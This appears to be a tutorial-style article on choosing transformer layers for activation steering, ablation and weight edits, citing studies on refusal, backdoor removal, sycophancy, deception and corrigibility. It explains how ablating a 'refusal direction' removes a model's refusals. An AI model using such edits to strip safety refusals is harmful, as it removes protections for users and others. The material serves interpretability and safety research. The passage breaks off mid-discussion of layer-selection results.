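# Choosing which transformer layers to edit for targeted behaviour change

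## What it means to edit a layer

A large language model is a neural network that writes text one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. Nearly all are transformers, which process text through a stack of similar blocks, called layers, in order. Llama-3.3-70B, an open-weight model from Meta, has 80 layers. Developers usually change a model's behaviour by training it further or changing the instructions in its prompt. A third family of methods changes the model's internal computation directly. An experimenter finds a pattern of internal activity that goes with some behaviour, such as refusing a request or flattering the user, and then strengthens the pattern, deletes it, or alters the model's parameters so that they stop producing it. Most of these methods need no further training, so they take little compute, and researchers use them both to study and to control models.

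Anyone who uses activation steering has to choose which layer or layers to intervene at. In *Adversarial Robustness of Activation Steering in Large Language Models*, Le and Le (2026) note, citing earlier work, that this choice often matters as much as the method for finding the activation pattern used to steer the model.

### The residual stream

For every token in the text, a transformer carries a vector (a list of numbers) from the first layer to the last. Elhage, Nanda and colleagues (2021), in *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits*, call this vector the residual stream. It starts as the token's embedding, a fixed list of numbers that the model looks up for that token. Each layer has two parts: attention, which brings in information from other tokens, and a feed-forward network (MLP for short), which processes each token on its own. Both parts read the stream and add their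 result to it. Kim, Lampos and Drayson (2026), in *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack*, write the step for layer $\ell$ as

$$h_\ell = h_{\ell-1} + W_\ell^{\text{attn}} z_\ell^{\text{attn}} + W_\ell^{\text{mlp}} z_\ell^{\text{mlp}}$$

Here $h_\ell$ is the stream after layer $\ell$, each $z$ is what a part computes internally, and each $W$ is the matrix that turns that result into a vector of the stream's size. After the last layer, another matrix converts the stream into a score, or logit, for every token in the vocabulary. The softmax formula then turns the logits into probabilities for the next token.

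Since layers only add to the stream, the stream at any depth is the embedding plus everything the layers have written so far. Elhage and colleagues concluded that information stays in the stream unless a later layer deletes it by writing its negative. They saw hints that some neurons and attention heads do this. In Llama-3.3-70B the stream has 8,192 dimensions, so different layers can store different things along different directions. The editing methods rely on the hope that a behaviour, too, lies mostly along one direction.

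### Finding the direction

The usual way to find a steering vector is to compare contrastive prompts, which are two sets of texts, one that shows the behaviour and one that does not. *Steering Llama 2 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (Panickssery, Gabrieli and colleagues, 2023) uses multiple-choice questions. Each question appears twice, once followed by the letter of the answer that shows the behaviour and once by the letter of the opposite answer. The researchers run both versions through the model, record the residual stream at the answer letter, subtract the second recording from the first, and average the differences over all pairs. Because both versions contain the same question, most of the effect of its wording cancels out.

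The two sets need not come in pairs. With $\mu_\ell^+$ for the mean activation at layer $\ell$ on texts that show the behaviour and $\mu_\ell^-$ for the mean on the others, the difference-in-means vector is

$$v_\ell = \mu_\ell^+ - \mu_\ell^-$$

Each layer has its own $v_\ell$, which can also be computed without pairs. In *From Behavior to Mechanism*, Jalal-Kamali (2026) tested Llama-3.3-70B on 100 requests with a slightly awkward premise, such as drafting a message with an unkind angle. The model asked a clarifying question in 42 cases and mostly just answered in the rest. Subtracting the mean activation for the rest from the mean for those 42 gave a direction for asking clarifying questions.

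*Steer Like the LLM* (2026) mentions another way to find the direction, which is to take the weights of a probe, a small classifier that learns to use activations to tell the two sets apart. Jalal-Kamali found a regression-based alternative much less stable than difference-in-means. Directions fitted on two separate halves of the prompts had a cosine similarity of 0.82 with difference-in-means and 0.29 with the alternative (1 means the same direction, 0 means perpendicular). Each half had only 50 prompts, so this is weak evidence about larger samples.

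### Three kinds of edit

The simplest edit adds the vector to the stream while the model runs. With $\alpha$ for the steering strength:

$$h \leftarrow h + \alpha v$$

A positive $\alpha$ pushes towards the behaviour and a negative one away from it.

Directional ablation removes whatever the stream contains along the direction and leaves the rest alone. Let $r$ be $v$ scaled to length 1. The dot product $h \cdot r$ then measures how far $h$ extends along $r$, and the edit subtracts exactly that much:

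$$h \leftarrow h - (h \cdot r)\, r$$

The third kind changes the model's parameters for good. It takes a matrix $W$ that writes to the stream and strips from it the ability to write along $r$:

$$W' = W - r r^{\top} W$$

Andy Arditi and colleagues removed refusals in this way in *Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* (2024), which also gives a short proof that the weight edit is equivalent to directional ablation. If the stream has no component along $r$ before a write, and the write adds none, it has none afterwards. The proof applies this step to each write in turn, so it holds only if the edit covers every matrix that writes to the stream, including the embedding table.

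Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) point out in *Steer2Edit* that run-time steering departs from the standard computation that fast inference software expects, whereas a model with edited weights runs like any other. Their method edits single attention heads and neurons rather than whole layers. Each gets a change of the form $\lambda\, r k^{\top}$, where $k$ points along $W^{\top} r$ and $\lambda$ depends on how strongly the component already writes along $r$. Projecting $r$ out of $W$ is the special case in which $\lambda$ is just large enough to cancel the component's whole contribution along $r$.

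### An example with numbers

This example uses a stream with two dimensions instead of thousands. At some layer, two prompts that show the behaviour give activations (4, 5) and (6, 3), with mean (5, 4). Two prompts that don't show it give (1, 1) and (3, −1), with mean (2, 0). The difference between the means is $v$ = (3, 4), which has length 5, so $r$ = $v$/5 = (0.6, 0.8).

Now a new prompt arrives with $h$ = (2, 1). Its component along $r$ is 2 × 0.6 + 1 × 0.8 = 2.

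- Adding $v$ at strength 0.5 gives (3.5, 3), and the component rises from 2 to 4.5.
- Ablation subtracts 2$r$ = (1.2, 1.6) and leaves (0.8, −0.6), whose component along $r$ is zero.

Suppose the next layer then writes (1, 2). That write has a component of 2.2 along $r$, so the ablated stream becomes (1.8, 1.4) and its component along $r$ returns, slightly larger than before the edit. If the experimenter has also projected $r$ out of the next layer's output matrix, the layer writes (−0.32, 0.24) instead. The stream becomes (0.48, −0.36), and its component along $r$ stays at zero.

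The choice of layers therefore depends on whether the edit adds or removes something, because a vector added at one layer carries forward, but later layers can write a removed component back. For this reason, Jalal-Kamali added the vector at layer 40 only and ablated it at all 80 layers.

### Four choices that are easy to run together

"Steering at layer 13" can mean several things. There is the extraction layer, from which the vector comes, and the intervention layer or layers, where the edit takes place. There are the token positions at which the experimenter reads the stream and later changes it. And there is the strength. *Activation Addition*, an early method that *Steering Language Models With Activation Engineering* (2023) introduced, already lists layer, coefficient and position as separate inputs, though it uses a single layer number for both extraction and intervention. Later work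 fills in the four choices in quite different ways:

| Work and edit | Extraction layer | Intervention layer | Token positions | Strength |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Panickssery and colleagues, adding (Llama 2 7B) | 13, after a sweep | 13; others in a transfer test | Read at the answer letter, added everywhere after the prompt | Multipliers, mostly −1 and 1 |
| Jalal-Kamali, adding | 40 | 40 | Read at the last prompt token, added everywhere | Unit vector times ±3, ±6 or ±12 |
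| Jalal-Kamali, ablating | 40 | All 80 | Read at the last prompt token | Whole component |
| Kim and colleagues, weight edit | Each of 12–34 | The same layers | Averaged over the response; the edit applies everywhere | Whole component |

A direction can be computed at one layer and applied at others. When Panickssery and colleagues added the vector from layer 13 at other layers, it still worked, and at some earlier layers it worked better than at layer 13. Kim and colleagues instead computed a separate direction for each layer they edited. They aimed to remove backdoors, hidden triggers that make a model give an attacker's chosen response, and their edit includes corrections that protect ordinary refusals. In a model with 34 layers, the first eleven can still write along the direction if the edit starts at layer 12, so the intervention is narrower than ablation at every layer, even though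 the formula is similar.

Position matters because each token has its own residual stream. A vector added at one token can affect other tokens only through attention in later layers. The strength of the edit may also vary by token. *Steer Like the LLM* computes a different coefficient for each position, on the view that a written instruction also affects some tokens more than others.

Strength and layer are hard to separate because the stream's length changes with depth. In *Selective Steering*, Dang and Ngo (2026) found that in Qwen2.5-7B it grows rapidly in the early layers, stays stable in the middle and rises steeply near the output. A vector of length 5 is a large push when the stream's length is 10 but a small one when it is 100, so an experimenter who tests all layers with the same vector length is also testing different relative strengths. Panickssery and colleagues left each layer's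 vector at its natural length and used one multiplier throughout, and they concede that this could have skewed which layer came out best. *Fitting Vision Adapters at Frontier Scales* (2026), which steers models that read images, deals with the problem by scaling each push to the average length of the stream at that layer. Jalal-Kamali's strongest push had a length of 12, about the same as the median stream length of 12.1.

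### Why depth should matter

Suppose an experimenter adds $\alpha v$ at layer $\ell$. *Towards Understanding Steering Strength* (2026) writes the stream at the end of the model as

$$h_{\text{final}} = h_\ell + \alpha v + R(\alpha)$$

where $R(\alpha)$ is the sum of everything that the later layers write once the push is in place. The vector has two routes to the output. It gets there directly, as the term $\alpha v$, and shifts the next-token scores in roughly the same way whatever the context. It also changes what the later layers read, and so changes $R$. An early edit has a long stretch of computation in $R$, while an edit near the top has almost none and must rely on the direct route. Asking a sensible clarifying question takes more than favouring a few words, so for behaviours of that kind the indirect route presumably does most of the work.

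It is also less predictable, because later layers can amplify a push. In *One Model, Many Minds* (2026), the angle between the steered and unsteered vectors grew from about 12° at the steered layer to over 40° at the last. In *Disentangling Direction and Magnitude in Transformer Representations* (2026), disturbances that turned the stream vector had grown 24.8 times by the final layer, while disturbances of the same initial size that changed its length had grown 7.8 times. Layer normalisation partly explains the difference. It rescales the stream to a standard size before each part of a layer uses it, which absorbs some changes of length. It also keeps $R$ bounded however large $\alpha$ becomes, so beyond some strength later layers cannot offset the push, and the added vector outweighs everything else in the stream.

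Later layers can also undo an edit. *Subliminal Clocks* (2026) examines diffusion language models, which refine a whole text over many passes. After a push at layer 6, probe readings at deeper layers drifted back to nearly what they were without the push, unless the push was extreme. Ordinary language models can compensate for deletions in a similar way. In *The Hydra Effect*, McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023) switched off one attention layer and found that another made up for part of the loss. *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) finds the same tendency across several models, though it is imperfect and noisy. One suggested cause is that some later neurons normally erase part of what an earlier component writes, so when that component is removed, they have nothing to erase. The effect of deleting something at a single layer may therefore understate how much that layer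 does in the intact model.

The effect of a steering vector can keep its full size through later layers and still change direction. *Small Vectors, Big Effects* (2025) trained a separate vector for each layer to improve reasoning, and found that the shift an early vector caused in later layers was nearly perpendicular to the vectors trained for those layers. The early vector still helped, but evidently by a different mechanism. This doesn't contradict the transfer result of Panickssery and colleagues, who inserted an unaltered vector at a new layer. But a vector's direction where it is added is a poor guide to how the residual stream will have shifted ten layers later.

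Edits can also come too late to have much effect. When Panickssery and colleagues added the layer-13 vector to Llama 2 7B at later layers, its effect dropped steeply from around layer 17 onwards, and they suggest that the model had already used the relevant information. *Line of Sight* (2025) provides a cleaner test of that idea in a model that reads images. It reports that steering the image tokens worked less well at deeper layers, and that wiping out those tokens after layer 12 made almost no difference to the text, so the later layers were no longer using them.

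The middle of the network is therefore a reasonable first guess. Jalal-Kamali chose layer 40 of 80 partly to leave half the network to act on the vector. The vector worked well there, but one can't infer from that alone how well it would have worked at layer 30 or 60.

### Measuring success and damage

Three kinds of measure show whether an edit has worked:

- **Rate of the behaviour:** the share of responses that show it. Jalal-Kamali's rate of clarifying questions on 50 test prompts went from 40% without steering to 86% at the strongest positive push and 0% at the strongest negative one.
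- **Choice probabilities:** the probability that the model gives to the answer matching the behaviour, or the difference between that answer's logit and the opposite answer's.
- **Judged answers:** scores that people or another model give to free text. Panickssery and colleagues had GPT-4 rate responses from 1 to 10.

An edit can have a good mean score and still move a number of inputs the wrong way. Le and Le call these inputs "anti-steerable".

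Damage has its own measures:

- **MMLU:** accuracy on multiple-choice questions in 57 subjects, a test of general knowledge.
- **GSM8K:** accuracy on school-level mathematics problems in words, which take several steps of reasoning.
- **Perplexity:** the exponential of the average negative log-probability per token of a text; a sharp rise in it is a warning of broken output.
- **KL divergence:** how far the edited model's next-token probabilities $q$ have moved from the original's $p$, computed as $\sum p \log(p/q)$; zero means no change.

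Different choices of layers can score best on the two sets of measures. On one backdoor in Gemma-3-4B, Kim and colleagues cut the attack's success rate to 3% by editing layers 12 to 34, and to zero by editing all 34. But the loss on capability tests was 4.05% with the wider edit, compared with 0.21% with the narrower one, and the KL divergence was 0.22, compared with 0.05.

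## Testing layers and keeping the best

The most direct way to choose a layer is to apply the edit at each candidate layer in turn, measure the change in behaviour and keep the layer that does best. Any other criterion is a guess about which layer will produce that change, and such guesses are risky because later layers can amplify, redirect or partly undo the edit's effect. Testing the whole edited model includes these interactions without requiring anyone to understand them first. The same test can also measure damage, to rule out layers where the edit works only by ruining the output.

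Some evidence for this view comes from knowledge editing, which changes single facts in a model. For example, an edit might make the model complete "Lionel Messi plays for" with "Inter Miami" instead of "FC Barcelona". Park and Jo (2026), in *Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, first traced which layers the models use to recall facts and then measured where edits worked best. The two ranges overlapped but were not identical, so they chose each model's layers based on the edit results.

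### A selection rule from work on refusal

*Refusal in Language Models Is Mediated by a Single Direction* gives an early and detailed example, a search for a single direction that controls refusal. The candidates were difference-in-means vectors, one for each combination of layer and token position between the end of the user's request and the start of the reply. With 32 layers and five such positions, there are 160 candidates.

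Full answers for every candidate would have taken a lot of compute, so Arditi and colleagues used a proxy. Each model tends to open its refusals with the same few words, and the total probability $P$ of those opening tokens approximates the probability of a refusal. Their refusal metric is the log-odds, $\log(P/(1-P))$, which is zero when $P$ is one half and still separates probabilities that lie very close to 0 or 1. It takes one pass over the prompt and no generated text. They used it on 32 harmful and 32 harmless requests, and gave each candidate three scores:

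- **Bypass score:** the mean refusal metric on harmful requests when the direction is ablated. A low value means that refusal depends on the direction.
- **Induce score:** the mean refusal metric on harmless requests when the vector is added.
- **KL score:** the KL divergence from the original model on harmless requests, again with the direction ablated.

The rule takes the candidate with the lowest bypass score, subject to three conditions. The induce score must be above zero, so that the direction can cause refusals as well as prevent them. The KL score must be below 0.1, which excludes directions whose removal disturbs ordinary requests. The layer must be in the first 80% of the network.

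The depth limit exists because the proxy covers only the first token of the reply. Near the output, a direction may correspond to one particular token, such as the "I" of "I cannot". Ablating it would improve the bypass score by keeping the model from writing that word, whether or not it still refused the request. Arditi and colleagues wanted a direction closer to the decision to refuse, so they left those layers out. The 80% limit is a heuristic, and a readout based on whole answers might not need it.

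The rule picked very different depths, even within one family of models (layer numbers here start from 0):

| Model | Layer chosen | Depth | Induce score (above 0) | KL score (below 0.1) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 14 of 32 | 44% | 5.94 | 0.073 |
| Llama 2 13B | 26 of 40 | 65% | 2.79 | 0.092 |
| Llama 2 70B | 21 of 80 | 26% | 5.19 | 0.036 |
| Llama 3 8B | 12 of 32 | 38% | 7.68 | 0.064 |
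| Llama 3 70B | 25 of 80 | 31% | 0.13 | 0.021 |
| Qwen 72B | 62 of 80 | 78% | 1.89 | 0.034 |

This spread favours testing, since always taking the middle layer would have meant editing a layer far from the winning one in several models. The middle layer might still have scored almost as well, because the winning scores alone don't show how close the runners-up came. Some of the choices also depended on the exact thresholds. Qwen 72B's layer is just inside the depth limit, Llama 3 70B barely met the condition on inducing refusal, and a KL limit of 0.09 would have ruled out the direction chosen for Llama 2 13B.

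The KL condition limited damage reasonably well. In most of the 13 models, scores on MMLU and GSM8K stayed close to the originals. But accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of whether models repeat common falsehoods, consistently fell, by 1.0 to 3.5 points in the largest model of each family. Arditi and colleagues note that some of its questions come close to topics that models refuse. The KL condition checks the next token after 32 harmless requests, so it could easily miss such a loss. Arditi and colleagues describe their extraction method as probably not optimal and present the result as proof that such a direction exists.

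### The layer sweep

In the refusal work, the direction comes from the chosen layer but is ablated at every layer. Panickssery and colleagues used one sweep to choose the extraction layer and the intervention layer together. At each layer, they added that layer's own vector with multipliers of −1 and 1, and measured how much the probability of the answer showing the behaviour changed on 50 held-out multiple-choice questions for each of seven behaviours. The effect peaked at similar depths for all seven, around layer 13 in Llama 2 7B and usually at layer 14 or 15 in the 13B model. *Scaling laws for activation steering with Llama 2 models and refusal mechanisms* (2025) extends the procedure to the 70B model and sweeps every layer of all three sizes on the refusal questions.

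On Llama 2 7B, the sweep selects layer 13 and the refusal rule selects layer 14. On the 13B model, the sweep selects layer 14 or 15, while the refusal rule selects layer 26. The two studies used different prompts and token positions. They also ranked layers by different edits, since the refusal rule minimises a score under ablation and the sweep measures the effect of addition. The best layer in a model depends on the edit and how it is scored.

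### Blocks of layers

Several recent methods test groups of neighbouring layers. Bajwa and Poesio (2026), in *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models*, studied deception, awareness that a situation is high-stakes, and sycophancy (agreeing with a user's false claim) in the 32-layer Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. They showed the model a transcript, asked whether the behaviour was present, and recorded $D$, the probability of "yes" minus the probability of "no". The normalised indirect effect of steering is then

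$$\text{NIE} = \frac{D_{\text{steered}} - D_{\text{off}}}{D_{\text{on}} - D_{\text{off}}}$$

where $D_{\text{off}}$ is the average for transcripts without the behaviour, $D_{\text{on}}$ the average for transcripts with it, and $D_{\text{steered}}$ the average for the first group after steering. If $D_{\text{off}}$ is −0.6, $D_{\text{on}}$ is 0.4 and steering brings the first group to −0.1, the effect is 0.5, or half the gap.

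Bajwa and Poesio measured this effect one layer at a time, then summed it over each block of five consecutive layers (a 32-layer model has 28 such blocks). They preferred a block to a single layer because the effect was spread over neighbouring layers. The sums were highest at layers 11–15 for deception and 6–10 for the other two behaviours.

Adding the values up assumes that steering five layers at once has about the same effect as the sum of steering each one separately. The sycophancy results suggest that this assumption may not hold. The sweep used a strength of 1, which moves the average activation without the behaviour exactly onto the average with it. When Bajwa and Poesio steered the whole block at that strength with the same kind of vector, the normalised indirect effect on held-out examples was −0.53, meaning that the readout moved in the wrong direction. The five full-strength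 changes probably overshot, since each one carries forward into the next layer. Consistent with this explanation, the coherence of the model's answers fell from 9.67 at strength 0.5 to 2.88 at strength 1, on a scale of 1 to 10. Testing each block as a whole would have exposed the problem, and it takes 28 tests, compared with 32 for the layer-by-layer sweep.

Park and Jo tested whole blocks. They moved a window of four layers through the network one layer at a time, made the edit in all four, and measured efficacy, which is how often the edited model gives the new fact. The other two standard measures in knowledge editing are generalisation, which is the same rate on paraphrased prompts, and specificity, which is how often the model still answers correctly about other subjects that share the original fact, such as a different Barcelona player. Edits succeeded over a broad range of layers,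 and efficacy and generalisation were highest in the early-to-middle layers. But ranking windows on these two measures alone could favour one where the edit makes the model place every Barcelona player in Miami, an error that specificity would reveal. Park and Jo caution that specificity can only be interpreted by comparing it with its value before the edit, because a model that already answered the neighbouring questions incorrectly will score low anyway.

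The right outcome to measure also depends on what comes after the edit. Guang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *ASRU*, wanted image-reading models to forget certain people and decline questions about them naturally. Their edit changes one matrix in one layer to move activations for those people towards those for faces the model has never seen. To choose the layer in Qwen3-VL-4B, they tried candidates in the middle of the network, generated answers and counted refusals. The refusal rates were 4.6% at layer 16, 8.0% at layer 17 and 7.8% at layer 18, and they chose layer 17.

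A refusal rate of 8% can be enough at this stage, though it would be a poor final result, because the reinforcement learning that follows rewards refusals the model already produces occasionally. Steering at the chosen layer only has to make those refusals common enough to reward. Without the steering stage, the average quality rating of answers from the larger Qwen3-VL-8B fell from 3.01 to 0.27 out of 5.

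### What a sweep costs

Testing can quickly require a lot of generation and grading. Testing every combination of 32 layers, 8 strengths and 200 prompts takes 32 × 8 × 200 = 51,200 generations. If each answer runs to 512 tokens, the limit Arditi and colleagues used in their final evaluations, that is about 26 million tokens, and a person or program then has to grade the answers. An 80-layer model needs 128,000 generations for the same strengths and prompts.

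This assumes one layer at a time, with the vector applied where it was extracted. If the extraction and intervention layers can differ, 32 layers give 1,024 pairs, and the grid grows to about 1.6 million generations. If any set of layers is allowed, there are $2^{32}$ subsets, or about 4.3 billion. Testing each subset on 200 prompts at a single strength would take roughly 860 billion generations. Experimenters can therefore test exhaustively only within a small family of choices fixed beforehand. If the layers must be consecutive, there are 528 possible blocks, or 28 if each block must have five layers. The best combination may well lie outside the chosen family, and the test results would not show whether it does.

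Experimenters also reduce computation by changing what they measure. The refusal metric needs three edited passes for each pair of validation requests, so 160 candidates and 32 pairs require 15,360 passes over short prompts and no text generation. Arditi and colleagues report that this takes about an hour for their largest models, which have 72 billion parameters. Panickssery and colleagues searched in two steps, first over layers at a fixed multiplier and then over multipliers at the best layer. In the example with 32 layers, this would take 6,400 + 1,600 = 8,000 generations instead of 51,200. Ranking layers by how well they separate the two sets of contrastive prompts takes even less computation because it requires no edits.

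### Small validation sets

The best layer in a sweep tends to have a measured success rate above its true rate. Suppose an edit has a true success rate of 50% at every one of 32 layers, and each layer is tested on 50 prompts. The standard error of each measured rate is $\sqrt{0.5 \times 0.5/50}$, or about 7 percentage points. If the errors are independent, the highest of the 32 measured rates will average about 65% by luck alone. In real sweeps the bias is still upward but smaller, because every layer is tested on the same prompts and so shares part of the error.

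Measuring the final effect on a fresh set of prompts removes the bias from the reported figure. Arditi and colleagues used separate sets for computing directions, choosing among them and evaluating the result. Panickssery and colleagues chose their layer on the same held-out questions they used to measure the reported effects, so those effects are probably a little too high. The peak itself still seems real, because seven behaviours with different questions peaked at nearly the same layer, which would rarely happen by chance.

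Fresh prompts don't help with near-ties. Guang and colleagues' refusal rates for layers 17 and 18 differ by 0.2 percentage points. Each layer would need about 145,000 independent generations for that gap to be twice its standard error, whereas about 400 are enough to separate layer 17 from layer 16. A tie between neighbours does little harm, because either layer will work. A strong layer between two weak neighbours is more suspicious. Panickssery and colleagues found that vectors from nearby layers point in similar directions, so one would expect their effects to be similar too.

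A validation set can also be too narrow. *There Is More to Refusal in Large Language Models* (2026) finds distinct directions for 11 kinds of refusal. Refusals for safety or content policy reasons resemble one another more than they resemble refusals of unclear requests or of tasks the model can't do. A layer chosen on harmful requests may therefore not be the best for those other refusals. This may matter less in practice than the differences between the directions suggest, because steering along each of them led to much the same trade-off between refusal and over-refusal.

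### One strength for every layer

Many sweeps use the same multiplier at every layer, which makes the comparison doubtful because the residual stream vector gets longer with depth. Bajwa and Poesio calibrate their vectors so that a strength of 1 always moves activations by the gap between the two class averages, which puts different kinds of vector on the same scale. But a difference-in-means vector's length is already that gap, so the calibration doesn't establish whether the same multiple works best at every layer.

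The effect of an edit can be far from proportional to its strength. For Qwen3-VL-4B, Guang and colleagues report a refusal rate of 1% at strengths of 0.2, 0.3 and 1.0, and 5% at 3.0. Comparing layers at strength 1.0 would have meant comparing refusal rates near zero. They used layer 17 in all three of their models but settled on strengths of 3, 0.2 and 0.8.

A two-step search, which chooses a layer at one strength and then tunes the strength, can choose the wrong layer. Suppose layer 10 changes 30% of answers at strength 1 and 35% at strength 2, while layer 15 changes 20% and then 60%. A sweep at strength 1 picks layer 10, and no later tuning at that layer will match the 60% possible at layer 15. Trying two or three strengths per layer would catch the reversal but take two or three times as much compute. The fairest comparison sets each layer's strength so that every layer does equal damage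 to the model's capabilities, which requires measuring behaviour and capability together. Full ablation avoids the problem because it has no strength setting.

### Multiple-choice readouts and free text

Testing layers supports a choice of layer only for the outcome measured. Panickssery and colleagues chose layer 13 by the probabilities of answer letters, then had GPT-4 rate free-text answers from Llama 2 7B at that layer. For corrigibility, a willingness to accept correction from developers, the mean rating rose from 2.30 at a multiplier of −1 to 4.70 at a multiplier of 1. For refusal, it went from 4.60 to 4.62. Yet in multiple-choice tests on the 13B model, also at layer 13, the probability of the refusing answer rose from 0.56 to 0.86 over the same range. The models differ in size, so this isn't an exact comparison, but Arditi and colleagues also describe that refusal vector as effective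 in multiple choice and not in long answers. Another layer might have worked for free-text refusal, but the sweep measured only the probabilities of answer letters.

Bajwa and Poesio directly compared the yes-or-no readout with a language model's ratings of free text on a scale from 1 to 10. On high-stakes conversations from a source unlike the training data, steering at strength 2 moved the readout by 1.34 times the full gap, but the rating only rose from 1.67 to 2.38. On examples like the training data, the two measures agreed much better, and the rating rose from 4.08 to 7.54. For sycophancy at strength 1, the readout moved the wrong way while the rating rose from about 1 to 9.71. Each rating averages only 24 answers from a single judge that nobody had checked against human raters, so the exact values are uncertain, but a rise that large is unlikely to be noise.

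One explanation is that the readout measures how the model judges somebody else's transcript, which is a different task from writing its own reply. That judgement may be what matters for a monitoring tool, but the final choice of layer for an edit meant to change behaviour needs to be based on replies the model writes itself. Arditi and colleagues used their one-token metric to pick a direction, then confirmed its effect on full answers to 100 harmful and 100 harmless requests.

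Layers can be chosen in the same way. An experimenter can rank all 32 layers with a readout that takes little compute, then test the top three at 8 strengths on 200 free-text prompts. That takes 4,800 generations, less than a tenth of the full grid. This method misses the best layer if the readout ranks it below third, and the sycophancy results suggest that is a real possibility. The experimenter can check for this with relatively little extra compute by also testing a few layers from other depths, whatever their rank.

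## Scoring layers by how well they separate two kinds of prompt

A separation score measures how far apart the activations for two sets of contrastive prompts are at each layer, and the experimenter then steers at the layer where they are furthest apart. Calculating it takes only simple arithmetic on the activations already used to build the steering vectors, so unlike a sweep, it needs no runs of the edited model.

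This approach takes little compute, and there is also reason to expect edits to work better at layers that separate the two sets well. Where the sets form distinct clusters, adding $v_\ell$ moves a typical activation from one cluster into the other, so later layers receive roughly what they would have received if the model had been showing the behaviour anyway. Where the clusters overlap heavily, the difference between their means is small compared with the ordinary variation among prompts, and may be largely due to chance. The weakness of this argument is that it assumes later layers use whatever separates the sets, when a difference can be obvious in the activations and have no effect on the output.

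### Four measures of separation

The simplest score is the distance between the two means, which is the length of the difference-in-means vector:

$$\lVert v_\ell \rVert = \lVert \mu_\ell^+ - \mu_\ell^- \rVert$$

The score doesn't account for how widely each set of activations spreads around its own mean. It also depends on scale, so doubling the length of every activation at a layer would double the score.

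Cosine similarity compares the directions of the two means and disregards their lengths:

$$\cos(\mu_\ell^+, \mu_\ell^-) = \frac{\mu_\ell^+ \cdot \mu_\ell^-}{\lVert \mu_\ell^+ \rVert \, \lVert \mu_\ell^- \rVert}$$

A lower value means more separation. The score also ignores scatter within each set, and anything the two sets have in common pulls it towards 1. For example, the means (10, 1) and (10, −1) lie on opposite sides of zero in the second dimension, but their cosine similarity is 0.98 because of the shared 10, without which the similarity would be −1.

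The discriminability index, $d'$, compares the gap with the scatter. Hundia, Agrawal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, compute it in two steps. They first project every activation $a$ onto the line through the two means, with $m_\ell$ for the point halfway between them:

$$\kappa_a = \frac{2\,(a - m_\ell) \cdot v_\ell}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert^2}$$

The factor of 2 puts the mean of one set at −1 and the mean of the other at +1. The index is then the gap between the two averages of $\kappa$ divided by the typical spread within a set:

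$$d' = \frac{|\text{mean}(\kappa^+) - \text{mean}(\kappa^-)|}{\sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\left(\text{var}(\kappa^+) + \text{var}(\kappa^-)\right)}}$$

This index equals $\lVert v_\ell \rVert / s$, where $s$ is the standard deviation of the activations along $v_\ell$, pooled over the two sets, so the scale of the activations cancels out. It does not account for variation at right angles to $v_\ell$ or for the pairing between a text that shows the behaviour and its counterpart that does not.

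The Fisher ratio uses the same two ingredients. It divides the variation between the sets, measured along $v_\ell$, by the total variation along $v_\ell$. For two sets of equal size, that works out to

$$D = \frac{\lVert v_\ell \rVert^2}{\lVert v_\ell \rVert^2 + 4s^2} = \frac{d'^2}{d'^2 + 4}$$

On the same activations, the Fisher ratio $D$ and $d'$ therefore rank layers in the same order. The only difference is that $D$ can't exceed 1. Raising $d'$ from 1 to 2 lifts $D$ from 0.20 to 0.50, while raising it from 5 to 10 lifts $D$ only from 0.86 to 0.96. These smaller increases at high $d'$ matter when a method adds $D$ to another score.

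Both measures are too high when computed from the same examples that define $v_\ell$, because $v_\ell$ then points partly along chance differences between the two samples. For two sets of $N$ independent examples with no real difference between them, $d'$ is near $\sqrt{2k/N}$, where $k$ is the effective number of dimensions in which the activations vary. With 128 examples in each set and $k = 100$, $d'$ would be near 1.25. Because $k$ can change from layer to layer, the error could also affect the ranking. The error is smaller for pairs that share a prompt, because most of the shared variation cancels. Computing $v_\ell$ on half the pairs and $d'$ on the other half removes the bias.

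### When the scores disagree

Suppose layer A is near a model's output and layer B is in its first half. At layer A, the mean activations of the two prompt sets are 6 apart, and each set has a standard deviation of 4 along the line between the means. At layer B, the means are 3 apart and the standard deviation is 1. The activations also share a component perpendicular to that line, with length 40 at layer A and 10 at layer B.

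| Score | Layer A | Layer B | Layer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between means | 6 | 3 | A |
| $d'$ | 1.5 | 3 | B |
| Fisher ratio | 0.36 | 0.69 | B |
| Cosine similarity (lower is better) | 0.989 | 0.956 | B |

If both sets follow a normal distribution, a cut-off halfway between the means misclassifies 23% of prompts at layer A and 7% at layer B. Layer B is clearly the better choice by that standard, even though the raw distance between the means is larger at layer A. Ranking the layers by cosine similarity also puts layer B first here, but only because the common component is shorter there. If the standard deviation at layer B rose from 1 to 4, $d'$ would fall from 3 to 0.75, but the cosine similarity would stay the same.

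Layer A's larger gap may come entirely from its longer activations. Relative to the common component, the gap is 6/40 = 0.15 at layer A and 3/10 = 0.30 at layer B, so after layer normalisation the layers that follow A receive a smaller difference than those that follow B. In models such as Qwen2.5-7B, whose stream grows steeply near the output, the last layers tend to score highest on raw distance, but an edit there can come too late. Some of the increase with depth may still be real, because Dang and Ngo report that the two sets become easier to tell apart in the middle-to-late layers, but raw distance mixes this with the stream's growth. Dividing raw distance by the average length of the stream corrects for growth but not for scatter, while $d'$ corrects for both.

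### How well $d'$ finds a good layer

In earlier work, $d'$ predicted which behaviours would steer well at one fixed layer. Hundia and colleagues tested whether it could also be used to choose the layer. They used three models (Gemma-2-9B-IT, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B) and five behaviours: sycophancy, hallucination, corrigibility, resistance to shutdown, and a preference for small rewards now over larger ones later. Each behaviour had 300 multiple-choice questions for computing the steering vectors, 50 for validation and 50 for testing.

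A full sweep covered layers 10 to 31 at five strengths, or 110 steered runs for each behaviour and model. They compared its winner with the layer that had the highest $d'$, which takes 5 runs because the strength still needs tuning, and with the best of the three highest-scoring layers, which takes 15. Their measure was the share of the sweep's improvement that each shortcut recovers. If $a$ is the rate of answers that show the behaviour, this is

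$$\frac{a_{\text{selected}} - a_{\text{unsteered}}}{a_{\text{best}} - a_{\text{unsteered}}}$$

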